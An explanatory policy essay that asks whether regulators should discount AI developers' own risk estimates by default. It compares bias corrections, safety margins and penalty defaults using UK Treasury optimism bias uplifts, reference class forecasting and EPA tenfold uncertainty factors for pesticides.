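# Should regulators discount AI developers' own safety claims by default?

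## What a default adjustment is and what it changes

Before releasing an advanced AI system, developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind assess how much harm it could do. They test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, judge how well their safeguards would hold, and write up a conclusion. Regulators mostly start from this *reported risk*, which is the developer's own statement of how likely or how severe harm from its system is, given as a number or as a verbal rating such as "low".

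A *default adjustment* is a change a regulator makes to a developer's reported figure to make it more pessimistic, unless the developer earns an exemption. If the adjustment is a factor of ten, the regulator treats a reported chance of 1 in 20,000 a year as 1 in 2,000. Governments already adjust some other self-interested estimates this way. The British Treasury, for example, has officials add a percentage (an *uplift*) to the forecast cost of public projects because earlier forecasts were too low. Whether AI regulators should do the same depends on why a developer's figure might be wrong and how the adjustment would change the decision.

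### Who holds the evidence

The developer has the model, the test results and the logs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outsiders often don't know what data a company trained on, what safety problems came up during development, or how the model did on internal evaluations. Companies have decent reasons for withholding some of this, including trade secrets and security, but a regulator who cannot see it cannot recompute the developer's figures. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) contrasted AI with aviation, where regulators may make sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology, and with finance, where they get privileged access to new products. In AI, the companies themselves or evaluators under contract to them do most of the checking, as Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) observed in *Catastrophic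 Liability*. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, thinks much of this reliance on companies is unavoidable, and wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to check developers' work in advance.

The developer also gains from a low risk figure, which lets it release sooner and with lighter safeguards. *Commons Ignorance* (Wagner 2004) argues that firms whose activities cause invisible harm usually know the most about it, but resist researching it and sharing what they find. It adds that the law makes this worse by imposing fines and new restrictions on firms that volunteer bad news. Wagner's evidence comes from polluters and makers of hazardous products. AI developers probably have a similar incentive, but it is less certain that theirs is as strong, because they also stand to lose a good deal if an accident shows that their reports were too optimistic.

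Developers lack some relevant information too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that transparency is only as useful as the information developers have. A company could show the regulator all its files and still make safety claims that are wrong.

### Optimism and shading

A figure can be too low without anyone lying. *Optimism bias* is the sincere tendency to expect better results than similar cases have had. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they would need 18 to 30 months. When asked about comparable teams, the curriculum expert among them recalled that about 40 percent had given up and none of the rest had finished in under seven years. The team carried on and took eight years.

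*Shading* is deliberately reporting a lower risk than one believes. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, calls the equivalent in that field strategic misrepresentation. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) gives one engineer's reason for low cost estimates: "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". In 2003, Flyvbjerg and Kahneman argued in print over whether optimism or strategic misrepresentation explains cost overruns, and they eventually agreed that both do. In their shared view, optimism is present almost everywhere, while deliberate distortion increases with the stakes and the pressure on the forecaster. Both would seem to be high for a frontier AI company deciding on a flagship release, but applying this view to AI companies is an extrapolation from railways and bridges, not a finding about the companies themselves.

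Optimism and deliberate understatement both lower the estimate, and the regulator sees only the estimate. The motive therefore hardly matters when the regulator uses past errors to size a correction, but it matters a lot for the remedy. Seeing how similar cases turned out may help an optimist, though only somewhat, since Kahneman and Tversky found that such errors stay compelling even to people who know about them. It won't help someone who already knows their estimate is too low. For that case, *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) recommends strict audits of forecasts and criminal penalties for purposely misleading ones. A developer that deliberately understates can also offset a known correction factor by understating further, which a sincere optimist would not think of doing.

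### Three kinds of adjustment

A *bias correction* is an adjustment sized to cancel the average past error of similar reports. It requires a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases with known outcomes that is broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable with the new case. The past errors must also tend in one direction, because if they average out to zero there is nothing to correct, even when individual errors are large. Rail projects in Flyvbjerg's data cost on average 44.7 percent more than forecast, and he argues that poor data or poor models alone would have produced errors in both directions, averaging near zero.

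A *safety margin* allows for uncertainty, and it can be justified even when reports are correct on average. Suppose a regulator tolerates a yearly risk of 100 in a million, and every system in a group has a reported risk of 50 in a million. The true risk is 20 in a million for three quarters of them and 140 for the rest. The true risks average 50, so a bias correction would change nothing, yet one system in four is over the limit. Multiplying every reported risk by more than 2 would stop the dangerous quarter, but it would also stop the safe three quarters. To justify that, a regulator needs evidence about how widely errors vary and a judgement that missing a danger is far worse than refusing a safe system.

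Engineers routinely make this trade when they design a bridge to bear twice its maximum load. According to Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, such safety factors guard against heavier loads and worse materials than the designer foresaw, and also against imperfect theory, unknown ways of failing and human error. It is hard to assign probabilities to the last three, because a calculation can hardly correct for the possibility that it is itself mistaken. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder whose risk analysis shows that a new ship is so unlikely to sink that lifeboats are not worth their cost. A good engineer would include them anyway. This argument applies well to AI, and it doesn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing. However, ignorance about how a system might fail is a reason to have some safety margin, not a reason to choose a factor of ten over a factor of three.

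A *penalty default* is an unfavourable assumption that applies when evidence is missing, meant to make the party that holds the evidence produce it. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner coined the term in 1989 for contract law. Their main example was an English case of 1854, in which a miller sued a carrier for profits lost through the late delivery of a crankshaft. The court refused because the carrier would be liable for those profits only if it had known of the special circumstances. Customers who would lose unusually large sums from a delay therefore have to tell the carrier before the goods leave. *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (Karkkainen 2006) extended the idea to regulation.

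Karkkainen's main regulatory example is California's Proposition 65, a 1986 ballot measure. It requires businesses to warn anyone they expose to listed carcinogens, unless they can show that the exposure poses no significant risk. The implementing rules define that as no more than one extra cancer case per 100,000 people over a lifetime of exposure. A business that meets an official numerical standard doesn't have to give the warning and avoids lawsuits over missing warnings. Companies that might have fought such standards elsewhere therefore had a reason to help the state write them, and California set nearly three hundred.

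The assumption behind a penalty default does not have to be probable. A regulator might treat an untested system as carrying a risk of 1 in 100 while privately thinking 1 in 50,000 more likely. The default does require that the developer could produce evidence about the risk at a bearable cost and would not do so otherwise. If nobody can produce that evidence, the default only penalises the developer. This is a real concern for AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluation organisation METR, describes the science of whether humans might lose control of AI systems as nascent, with no settled methods of measurement (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*).

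A regulator could defend the same factor of ten on any of these grounds, but the choice affects what would justify reducing or removing it. A bias correction would end after a run of accurate reports, a safety margin would shrink as measurement improved, and a penalty default should lapse once the developer supplies the documents. If the regulator doesn't say which ground it is using, a developer cannot know what it would have to show to get the factor changed.

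### A uniform factor is a stricter limit

Multiplying every reported risk by a fixed factor has the same effect as dividing the legal limit by that factor. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year and a developer reports a risk of 1 in 20,000, which passes. If the regulator multiplies every report by ten, the figure becomes 1 in 2,000 and the system fails. It would also fail if the regulator accepted the reported figure but lowered the limit to 1 in 100,000. With *r* for the reported risk, *k* for the factor and *L* for the limit, the adjusted test is *k* × *r* ≤ *L*, which is the same condition as *r* ≤ *L*/*k*. The same is true of verbal ratings. If the regulator reads every "low" as "moderate" and admits nothing above "low", it admits only systems reported as "very low".

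The limit here is hypothetical. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major jurisdiction has yet decided on acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, whereas aviation has long had a standard of one in a billion. A regulator who wants more caution could therefore choose a strict limit at the outset, and there is a case for doing so openly. In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), Nichols and Zeckhauser complained that American agencies were mixing up estimating risks with deciding what to do about them, so that policy choices passed for science. Hidden caution also compounds. If an estimate is the product of five independent quantities and the assessor doubles each one to be careful, the result is 32 times too high. A regulator's factor of ten would likewise multiply any margin the developer had already built in.

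A discount factor might still be useful as a legal convenience where a statute fixes the limit and the regulator may not change it, but it adds no information.

If the factor varies from case to case, it can separate developers whose reports are identical, which no limit on reported risk can do. Suppose two developers both report a risk of 1 in 50,000, under the limit of 1 in 10,000. One has had an *external review*, an assessment of its claims by a body outside the company, and the regulator accepts its figure. The other has not, so the regulator multiplies its figure by ten, to 1 in 5,000, and it fails. But the variation has to follow real differences in how far the reports can be trusted. Nichols and Zeckhauser pointed out that exaggerating all risks equally at least leaves them comparable, while exaggerating them unevenly distorts priorities and may lower safety overall.

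A factor can also change the result when officials use the risk figure to compare costs and benefits. Suppose an accident would cost $20 billion and a safeguard that would prevent it costs $4 million a year. If the annual chance of the accident is 1 in 20,000, the expected loss is $1 million a year, and the safeguard appears to cost more than it saves. A factor of ten raises the chance to 1 in 2,000 and the expected loss to $10 million, which makes the safeguard worth its cost. Officials can't tighten a pass mark instead, because this comparison doesn't have one. They could get the same result by valuing the accident at $200 billion, but every other decision that used that value would then rest on a false cost.

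### Burden of proof and presumptions

Nobody appears to have proposed or opposed a default discount on AI developers' risk figures by name; searches of the web and of research preprints since 2025 found no examples. The nearest proposals concern the *burden of proof*, the rule for which side loses if the evidence does not settle the question. *Affirmative safety* (2024) would have developers show that their activities keep risk below an acceptable level, as manufacturers in other high-risk industries must. A forum post, *Shifting the burden of proof*, objects to the habit of presuming a model safe whenever testers find no danger. The Future of Life Institute (2026), in a summary of its model bill on strict liability (liability without proof of fault), argues that victims cannot prove negligence when information about design and safety choices is held inside a few companies.

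Shifting the burden of proof to the developer does not by itself change the risk estimate. The developer could meet that burden with its own report of a 1 in 20,000 risk, if the regulator accepts the report at face value. A default adjustment changes how the regulator treats the report. It is a *rebuttable presumption*, something the regulator takes as true until the affected party proves otherwise. Here, the regulator presumes that the real risk is ten times the stated one. The EU AI Act already applies a different presumption to AI models. As Kierans and colleagues describe it, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. That presumption concerns what the model can do and does not settle how far to believe its developer.

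The standard objection to placing the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk comes from Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), which argues that the strong form of this idea forbids everything, because inaction also carries risks. For example, a regulator who holds back a useful medical system also does harm. An adjustment of stated size with an exemption is less vulnerable to this objection than a bare demand for proof of safety, unless no developer can meet the exemption's terms in practice.

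### Adjust, verify, or adjust where nobody has verified

Regulators could, by default, make every developer's figure more pessimistic and leave it to the developer to earn an exemption.

The main alternative to a default discount is to verify developers' claims without adjusting their figures, and most current policy discussion favors this approach. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, interpret California's reporting law this way, with companies disclosing their evidence and government bodies checking it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving outside assessors access to non-public information, and expects that access to matter more as developers publish less for fear of helping criminals. Companies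 are also moving toward verification. Leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a standards body to test models before deployment, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. If verification worked well, a discount would add little, because regulators would have better figures to use. But Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found open questions about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

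The remaining option is to adjust only where verification is missing, so that the discount works as a penalty default that developers can remove through outside review. Unlike a uniform factor, this adjustment varies with the evidence. But it requires claims that can be verified, and Cotra argues that companies' present claims about loss of control are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute cleanly, and that companies should first produce far more concrete evidence. A related difficulty affects the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that its main claim often takes a yes-or-no form, such as that deployment poses no unacceptable risk, although developers can seldom be certain of it. A reviewer can examine the argument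 behind such a claim, but a regulator has no number to multiply by ten until somebody attaches a probability or a level of confidence to it.

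## UK public projects: the Treasury's optimism bias uplifts

A construction budget is easier to adjust than a safety case because it is already a number and the project's actual cost becomes known within a few years. British governments have therefore been able to express a general distrust of their own officials' forecasts as published percentages, and researchers can check to some extent whether those percentages are accurate.

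*The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's guide to appraising spending proposals, sets the current rule, and departments must follow it for any significant public spending. At the start of an appraisal, officials must explicitly adjust for optimism bias by raising the estimated costs and timescales and lowering the estimated benefits. They should base the size of the adjustment on the average gap between forecasts and outcomes in past appraisals, using their own organisation's projects or those of similar public bodies. An organisation with no such record can use generic percentages instead. As planning gets more detailed, officials identify the project's specific risks and pay to prevent those that cost less to prevent than to suffer. They then reduce the adjustment in proportion to the risk they have removed.

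The uplifts correct for optimism bias, and a project team can work to reduce them. Because they apply to every project, applying them doesn't imply that any particular team is dishonest.

### The generic percentages

The generic percentages come from Mott MacDonald (2002), an engineering consultancy's study of how far large public projects had overrun. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* contains the resulting table of bounds and a procedure for moving between them.

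| Project type | Uplift on capital cost (lower to upper bound) | Uplift on duration of works (lower to upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 2% to 24% | 1% to 4% |
| Non-standard buildings | 4% to 51% | 2% to 39% |
| Standard civil engineering | 3% to 44% | 1% to 20% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 6% to 66% | 3% to 25% |
| Equipment and development | 10% to 200% | 10% to 54% |
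| Outsourcing | 0% to 41% (operating cost) | none given |

Officials first choose the project type. Buildings and civil engineering works count as non-standard if they are innovative, mostly unique, or especially complex or difficult to build. "Equipment and development" covers manufactured equipment, software and IT systems, and leading-edge projects. This type most resembles AI development and has the widest range in the table.

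Officials always start at the upper bound, which is the average overrun of past projects rather than the worst case. The overrun is measured from the outline business case, the second of three approval stages. A team that offers no evidence about its own project therefore starts with the historical average, which is milder than a penalty default might be.

Officials then reduce the uplift from its upper bound. Mott MacDonald divided each upper bound among the causes of past overruns. For the capital cost of non-standard buildings, an inadequate business case accounts for 23% of the bound, disputes and claims for 11%, and innovation for 9%. Officials give each cause a mitigation factor between 0 (the team has done nothing about it) and 1 (the team has dealt with it fully). If *u* is the upper bound, *s* is each cause's share and *m* is its mitigation factor, the reduced uplift is *u* × (1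 − the sum of all *s* × *m*), which officials apply to the estimated capital cost. Before they make any reduction, the team needs clear and tangible evidence that it has dealt with the cause, and somebody independent should verify that evidence. If the uplift is still high at the full business case, the project would not normally get approval.

The Treasury's worked example is a specialist hospital with an estimated capital cost of £100 million. Because it is a non-standard building, its uplift starts at the upper bound of 51%, which raises the forecast to £151 million. The team then considers only contractors who have delivered this type of project before, reuses a design that has recently worked elsewhere, reviews its research on demand, and inspects a site that the hospital trust has owned for at least twenty years. These measures fully deal with four causes of optimism bias, which together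 make up 15% of the upper bound. Work on the business case deals with 40% of a fifth cause, which makes up 23% of the upper bound, so this removes another 9.2%. Together, these reductions cut the uplift by about 24%, from 51% to 39%, and the forecast falls to £139 million. The measures cost £890,000. By the time the team signs a contract, the uplift should ideally be down to the lower bound of 4%, for a forecast of £104 million plus the cost of managing the risks.

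So spending less than £1 million takes £12 million off the forecast. That rewards teams for producing evidence, but it also rewards them for exaggerating it. The 40% is a judgement, and if the team had claimed to have fixed the business case completely, the forecast would have dropped by another £7 million or so without any change to the building. The requirement for independent verification guards against this, but it may not always be enough. According to an article on the London School of Economics' blog, low adjustments caused part of the trouble with High Speed 2, a rail line whose estimated cost rose from £50 billion to £106 billion by 2020, and officials kept them low on the grounds that they had already identified the relevant risks. The Department for Transport instead said that detailed risk registers and data on actual costs replaced percentage uplifts altogether for the line's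 first phase. In both accounts, planners relied on their own list of risks in place of much of the generic uplift.

Mott MacDonald had too little data to recommend any percentages for benefits and most operating costs. For these, the Treasury instead asks officials to work out switching values, meaning how far benefits could fall or costs rise before the project stopped being worthwhile, and then to consider how likely that is. An AI regulator with no record of past errors in developers' estimates could do the same. If a developer reports a risk of 1 in 20,000 and the limit is 1 in 10,000, the decision changes only if the true risk is more than twice the reported figure. The regulator can ask whether an error that large is plausible, and doesn't need to settle on a multiplier first.

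### Reference class forecasting

Mott MacDonald published ranges but not the distributions behind them, and it combined estimates from different approval stages. Flyvbjerg (2004), in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, complained that readers therefore could not tell which stage's estimate the uplifts applied to, or whether the upper bound was an average or closer to a bad case.

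Flyvbjerg's alternative, which he set out for the Department for Transport, was *reference class forecasting*. Planners choose a reference class of finished projects, normally at least ten, and plot how far each one overran. They then place the new project in that distribution, usually as an average member, without trying to predict the specific events that might raise its cost. Placing the project takes some intuition, and Flyvbjerg warned that optimism could return at that step.

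Officials who have the whole distribution of overruns can choose how much risk of an overrun to accept. In Flyvbjerg's data, half of road projects overran by more than 15%, and one in five by more than 32%. A motorway estimated at £100 million therefore needs a budget of £115 million for an even chance of staying within it, and £132 million for a four in five chance. The first £15 million is roughly a bias correction, and the other £17 million is a safety margin. Readers of the budget can see the two separately, which they can't do with the Treasury's single percentages. Flyvbjerg recommended the even-chance budget only for funders who are happy to take a high risk, or who pay for so many projects that savings on some can cover overruns on others.

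In *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, the consultancy Oxford Global Projects (2020) rebuilt these distributions with far more data, including 355 rail projects instead of 46. The overruns below are relative to the estimate, before any allowance for risk, at the full business case, the last of the three approval stages.

| Project type | Projects | Mean overrun | Median overrun | 80th percentile |
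|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 355 | 30% | 19% | 60% |
| Roads | 977 | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 117 | 28% | 20% | 62% |
| Buildings | 149 | 44% | 13% | 84% |
| IT | 5,303 | 42% | 0% | 50% |

In the IT row, the median overrun is zero, meaning that at least half of the projects cost no more than forecast, yet the average is 42%. This can happen when a minority of projects go far over budget. In a hypothetical group of ten IT projects with budgets of £10 million each, six finish on budget, two cost £13 million and two cost £28 million. The total is £142 million, so the mean overrun is 42% and the median is zero. A flat uplift of 42% would match that total, but it would give each project £14.2 million, which is too much for eight of them and about half of what the other two need.

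A treasury can tolerate this because it funds all the projects, so the surplus on eight covers the shortfall on two. A safety regulator can't offset errors this way, because extra caution about eight harmless AI systems does nothing to contain two dangerous ones. If developers' errors are distributed like IT overruns, a discount set at the average error would burden most developers unnecessarily and still be far too small for the worst cases. It isn't known whether they are, but software is the closest of these project types to AI.

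The answer also depends heavily on the choice of class. The 171 British IT projects in the sample overran by 9% on average, a fraction of the figure for the whole sample, which is nearly two thirds North American. *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* (De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the new work for the department and compared it with the uplifts then in official use. For roads and rail at the earliest approval stage, the old and new figures were fairly close. For IT, the department was still recommending Mott MacDonald's older generic figure of 200%, against a new average of 69%, and the reviewers suspected that the 200% was out of date or had never been right.

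### Evidence that uplifts improve forecasts

In the largest British test, De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues studied 2,050 projects run by Network Rail, which operates the country's railway infrastructure. Their 2015 report, *Optimism Bias Study*, compared final costs with forecasts that already included an allowance for risk. Under Network Rail's guidelines, planners add 60% to the basic estimate at the first planning stage and 40% at the second. From the third stage on, they use the average result of a computer simulation of the project's risks. Final costs were on average only 7% higher than these forecasts, ranging from 3% higher at the first stage to 18% at the third. The Department for Transport concluded from this that the uplifts and contingencies in use produced reasonably accurate estimates.

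The result is encouraging but has several weak points. Network Rail did not record the allowances separately, so the researchers had to assume that planners had followed the guidelines on average. They also removed entries with overruns above 500% or underspends of more than 50%, which they took to be data errors or major changes of scope. Half of the projects cost about £500,000 or less, so they are a poor guide to large schemes. The sample could include only finished projects, which the department acknowledged left out a whole programme of current rail improvements. Projects in serious trouble are more likely than others to be unfinished.

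Oxford Global Projects summarised other evidence for the department, from studies comparing reference class forecasting with rival methods. The most convincing studies test predictions on projects that were not used to set the uplift. Bayram and Al-Jibouri took 420 building projects in Turkey, derived uplifts from three quarters of them and predicted the final cost of the rest more accurately than conventional estimates had. The method did best before the design stage, while statistical models did better afterwards. Batselier and Vanhoucke found that it also beat two standard forecasting techniques on 56 construction projects, and that the narrowest class, projects from the same company, gave the most accurate cost forecasts. But Walczak and Majchrzak tried it on 65 projects at a chemical company and concluded that it suits only large, homogeneous projects.

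Two of the other studies, on nine and ten British offshore wind farms, prove little. They concluded that a project is more likely to stay within budget if planners raise the budget, which would be true of any project. A study of 399 political forecasters is more relevant to AI because they were estimating the probability of events rather than construction costs. Training in probabilistic reasoning made them more accurate, and the part that helped most was comparing each question with similar past cases.

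De Reyck and colleagues judged the 2020 analysis rigorous on the whole, but they could neither replicate it nor run their own because the project records were confidential. They asked for a test like the Turkish one, which would use one part of the data to predict the other, and for better evidence that 20 to 30 past projects are enough for a reliable reference class. They also objected to dropping the most extreme 5% of projects at each end before averaging, because extreme overruns are part of the risk an uplift is meant to cover.

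The figures for early planning stages also call for caution. For rail, roads, buildings, and bridges and tunnels, the 80th percentile is exactly 17 percentage points higher at the outline business case than at the full business case, and exactly 61 points higher at the stage before that. Separate measurements of four kinds of project are unlikely to match so exactly, so Oxford Global Projects probably added a common increment to all of them. The reviewers found something similar in the road figures, which matched to 13 decimal places at two different stages.

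The Department for Transport's *TAG: optimism bias workbook* makes the resulting curves public, but readers can't check the underlying project data from the curves. An AI regulator who derived a factor from confidential incident data would have the same problem. The regulator would be asking developers to accept a number on trust, which is what regulators dislike about developers' risk figures. The rail evidence is stronger on this point because Oxford Global Projects reanalysed Network Rail's database and got the same results as De Reyck and colleagues.

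### Budgets that grow to fill the allowance

Budgeting for cost overruns may also cause them. TransportXtra (2011) reported in *Treasury rethinks optimism bias amid fears it fuels cost increases* that the government planned to change how it costed transport projects because of concern that contingencies and optimism bias adjustments were driving costs up. The plan responded to a review by Infrastructure UK (2010), a Treasury unit that had gathered evidence from more than 300 organisations on how to build more cheaply.

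Flyvbjerg had warned in 2004 that budgets available to a project tend to get used, and that the project team knows much better than the department whether it really needs the money. In the rail study, the final cost of 26% of projects was identical to the first-stage forecast, allowance included. Final costs should scatter around a forecast, so a cluster at exactly the budgeted sum suggests that some teams spent the allowance because they had it. De Reyck and colleagues note that teams may instead have cut back the project when they reached the limit.

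This also weakens the 7% result. Final costs could have come close to the padded forecasts because the padding was the right size or because teams spent up to whatever figure they had, and the study cannot fully separate the two explanations. But the stronger claim that spending always grows to fill the allowance doesn't fit the data, because 52% of projects cost less than the forecast.

The standard reply is to base the decision on the higher figure but keep the extra money away from the project. De Reyck and colleagues recommend checking that a project would still be worthwhile at the higher cost, and holding any reserve centrally for many projects. They took this advice from the Infrastructure Risk Group's *Managing Cost Risk & Uncertainty In Infrastructure Projects* (2013), and it is now official policy under the Green Book. Officials calculate how much might be needed to cover the remaining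 optimism and risk, but typically do not give that sum to the project, because the government insures itself. This seems a good reply for public spending, provided that ministries do stop projects from spending the reserve.

### Uniform percentages and unlike projects

In 2017 the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, the British professional body, criticised the uplifts for a different reason. It complained to the National Infrastructure Commission that "massive contingency allowances" distort comparisons between projects (quoted in TransportXtra, 2017, *Rethink optimism bias, say actuaries*). Suppose two buildings are each estimated to cost £100 million and bring benefits of £140 million. The standard building gets an uplift of 24%, which raises its estimated cost to £124 million, and it passes. The non-standard building gets an uplift of 51%, which raises its estimated cost to £151 million,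 and it fails. If the second team had estimated its costs well, a good project would have been rejected because of its category.

However, unadjusted estimates would distort the comparison too. If non-standard buildings do overrun by more, unadjusted estimates favour them over standard ones, and within each type they favour the most optimistic team. So the objection is strong against an uplift of the wrong size, such as the 200% for IT, but much weaker against one that matches past overruns.

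The most recent criticism comes from the panel behind the Department for Transport's *Transport Appraisal Review* (2026). The panel thinks highly of the department's appraisal methods in general but finds that they give too little attention to costs. It had heard of cost estimates that relied on extremely outdated information. It says optimism bias estimates are "of little value unless they accurately differentiate between projects", and that officials should look at each project's geology, required permissions, complexity and likely causes of delay. The panel wants better evidence for distinguishing between projects, and does not propose abolishing the adjustments. Its chapter on costs contains no figures comparing adjusted forecasts with outcomes.

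Calling a uniform uplift "of little value" goes too far, because it can change the result when officials compare costs with benefits, just as a uniform factor on risk can. A railway expected to cost £100 million and bring £120 million in benefits looks worthwhile until officials add the 30% by which such projects have overrun on average. The Treasury can also use the uplift to estimate the cost of a whole programme, even when the uplift is wrong for each project in it.

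The other reply is that looking at each project's details is how forecasts became too optimistic. Flyvbjerg warned in 2004 that planners would return to this practice, and that there was then a 90% chance of optimism returning, judging by the record of conventional forecasts. Overruns had stayed high for 70 years, so he wanted planners to reduce uplifts only on firm evidence from finished projects. He allowed exceptions for individual projects with a very strong case, such as a planned railway whose cost per mile is visibly higher than that of earlier ones because the planners have already priced in the risks.

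Varying uplifts only with features that have predicted past overruns could partly satisfy both the panel and Flyvbjerg. De Reyck and colleagues searched for such features in the rail data. Overruns varied with the planning stage, whether a project renewed existing track or extended the network, and whether one organisation or a consortium ran it, but not reliably with region or project size. On average, projects run by one organisation met their forecasts, while consortium projects exceeded theirs by 12%. At the first planning stage, the resulting uplifts range from 41% for a simple extension to 67% for a complex renewal. Establishing these differences took data from some 2,000 finished projects.

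## Chemical safety: tenfold factors and conservative default values

Toxicologists have no record of outcomes comparable to Network Rail's 2,000 finished projects. They can't feed children a pesticide to find the harmful dose, and if small residues in food make people ill, those illnesses are hard to distinguish from ones with other causes. Regulators have nonetheless divided the results of animal studies by fixed numbers, usually factors of ten, since the 1950s. An AI regulator worried about rare disasters would also have to pick a number without a long record of outcomes.

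### From an animal dose to a human limit

A company that wants to sell a pesticide for use on food has to test it on animals. Researchers might give groups of rats different daily doses and look for harm. The regulator takes the highest dose at which they saw none, then divides it by ten because people may be more sensitive than rats, and by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calls the result a reference dose. EPA's *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993) defines this as a daily exposure likely to carry no appreciable risk over a lifetime, and puts the uncertainty in the estimate at perhaps a factor of ten.

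Suppose rats show no harm at 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Dividing by 100 gives 0.05, so a 20-kilogram child could take in 1 milligram a day. If the regulator adds another tenfold factor for children, the dose falls to 0.005 and the child's limit falls to 0.1 milligrams a day.

Regulators call these divisors *uncertainty factors*, and they add more when the data are poor. If even the lowest dose in a study did harm, they start from that dose and divide again, since the harmless dose must be lower. They may also divide again when they use a short study to estimate the effects of long exposure. *Application of the Food Quality Protection Act children's health safety factor* (Naidenko 2020) reports that the EPA did both for inhalation of the fungicide chlorothalonil. The EPA used a factor of 3 (a half-step, roughly the square root of ten) because the study found no harmless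 dose and a factor of 10 because the study was short, for a combined factor of 30.

The factors for differences between species and between people are safety margins, but the factors for missing studies work more like penalty defaults, because a company can remove them by doing the studies.

Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, the manufacturer or importer makes the first calculation of the exposure below which its substance should do no harm, using default *assessment factors* from the European Chemicals Agency. Under the agency's guidance, a company using a rat study divides the result by 4, because small animals process chemicals faster for their weight, and by 2.5 for other differences between species, which again makes ten. It then divides by 10 for variation among the general public, or by 5 for workers. If it is using a 90-day study to estimate the effects of lifetime exposure,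 it divides by a further 2, which brings the total for the general public to 200. A company may replace any of these factors with a figure based on data about its own substance if it can justify the change.

### How much evidence stood behind the number ten

In 1954 Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed dividing the harmless animal dose by 100 to get an acceptable daily intake of food additives, according to the encyclopedia article *Safety Factors*. Later toxicologists split the 100 into a factor of ten for differences between species and another for differences among people, so the tenfold factors are partly an explanation for a number already in use.

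Dourson and Stara (1983), in *Regulatory History and Experimental Support of Uncertainty (Safety) Factors*, later reviewed the available literature and concluded that it supported both the use of the factors and their size. The data were ratios between doses. For example, if the harmless dose in a long study is rarely less than a tenth of the harmless dose in a short one, it is reasonable to divide the short study's dose by ten when there is no long study.

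Researchers can collect such ratios for anything they can vary in a laboratory. Differences between people are harder to measure, because laboratory rats are much more alike than people and few experiments expose people to harmful doses. So the evidence is probably weakest for the factor meant to protect unusually sensitive people. Ten was a convenient round number that later proved defensible for many chemicals, and nobody derived it from a chosen level of protection.

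### The extra tenfold factor for children

In 1988 the EPA tried to ease restrictions on several pesticides that posed a very small cancer risk. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued and won because the Delaney Clause, a 1958 provision against carcinogens in processed food, made no exception for tiny risks. Also in 1988, Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences to study children's exposure to pesticides. The academy's 1993 report helped bring about a compromise, which *Two Decades of Enhancing Children’s Environmental Health Protection* describes as a response to both public concern about children and industry's complaint that the Delaney Clause was inflexible.

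The compromise was the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which requires the EPA to apply an extra tenfold margin for infants and children when it sets limits on pesticide residues in food. The margin accounts for possible harm before and after birth and for gaps in the data. The EPA may use a different margin only if reliable data show that it would be safe for children. Naidenko quotes guidance from 2002 that describes "a presumption in favor" of the extra margin. The rule is very close to a default adjustment with an exemption.

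EPA staff decide on the exemption by asking whether the company has submitted all the required toxicity studies, whether the exposure data are complete, and whether fetuses and infants are especially sensitive. They remove the factor if the data are complete and the pesticide either shows no special danger to the young or shows it only above a well-established dose. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has tallied the outcomes in two reports. *Children and Pesticides* covers the first 105 decisions, up to March 2000, and a 2013 report covers 412 decisions from 1996 to 2012.

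| Extra factor for children | Decisions up to March 2000 | Decisions from 1996 to 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no extra protection) | 53% | 61% |
| 3 | 22% | 14% |
| 10 (the default) | 20% | 22% |
| More than 10 | 5% | 3% |

In practice, therefore, the EPA usually does not apply the tenfold factor that the law sets as the default. Later reviews found the same pattern. The law professor Valerie Watnick and her co-author Sarah Beaumont reviewed more than 700 decisions from 2006 to 2024 and found the tenfold factor in 15 percent of them, as The Regulatory Review's *EPA, Pesticides, and Children’s Health* reports. Naidenko, who works for the Environmental Working Group, a campaigning organisation, looked at assessments from 2011 to 2019. Among pesticides other than organophosphates, a class of insecticides that can damage the nervous system, the EPA had added a factor for long-term exposure through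 food for 5 of 41 and for exposure through breathing for 11 of 27. It had applied the full tenfold factor to 11 of 12 organophosphates.

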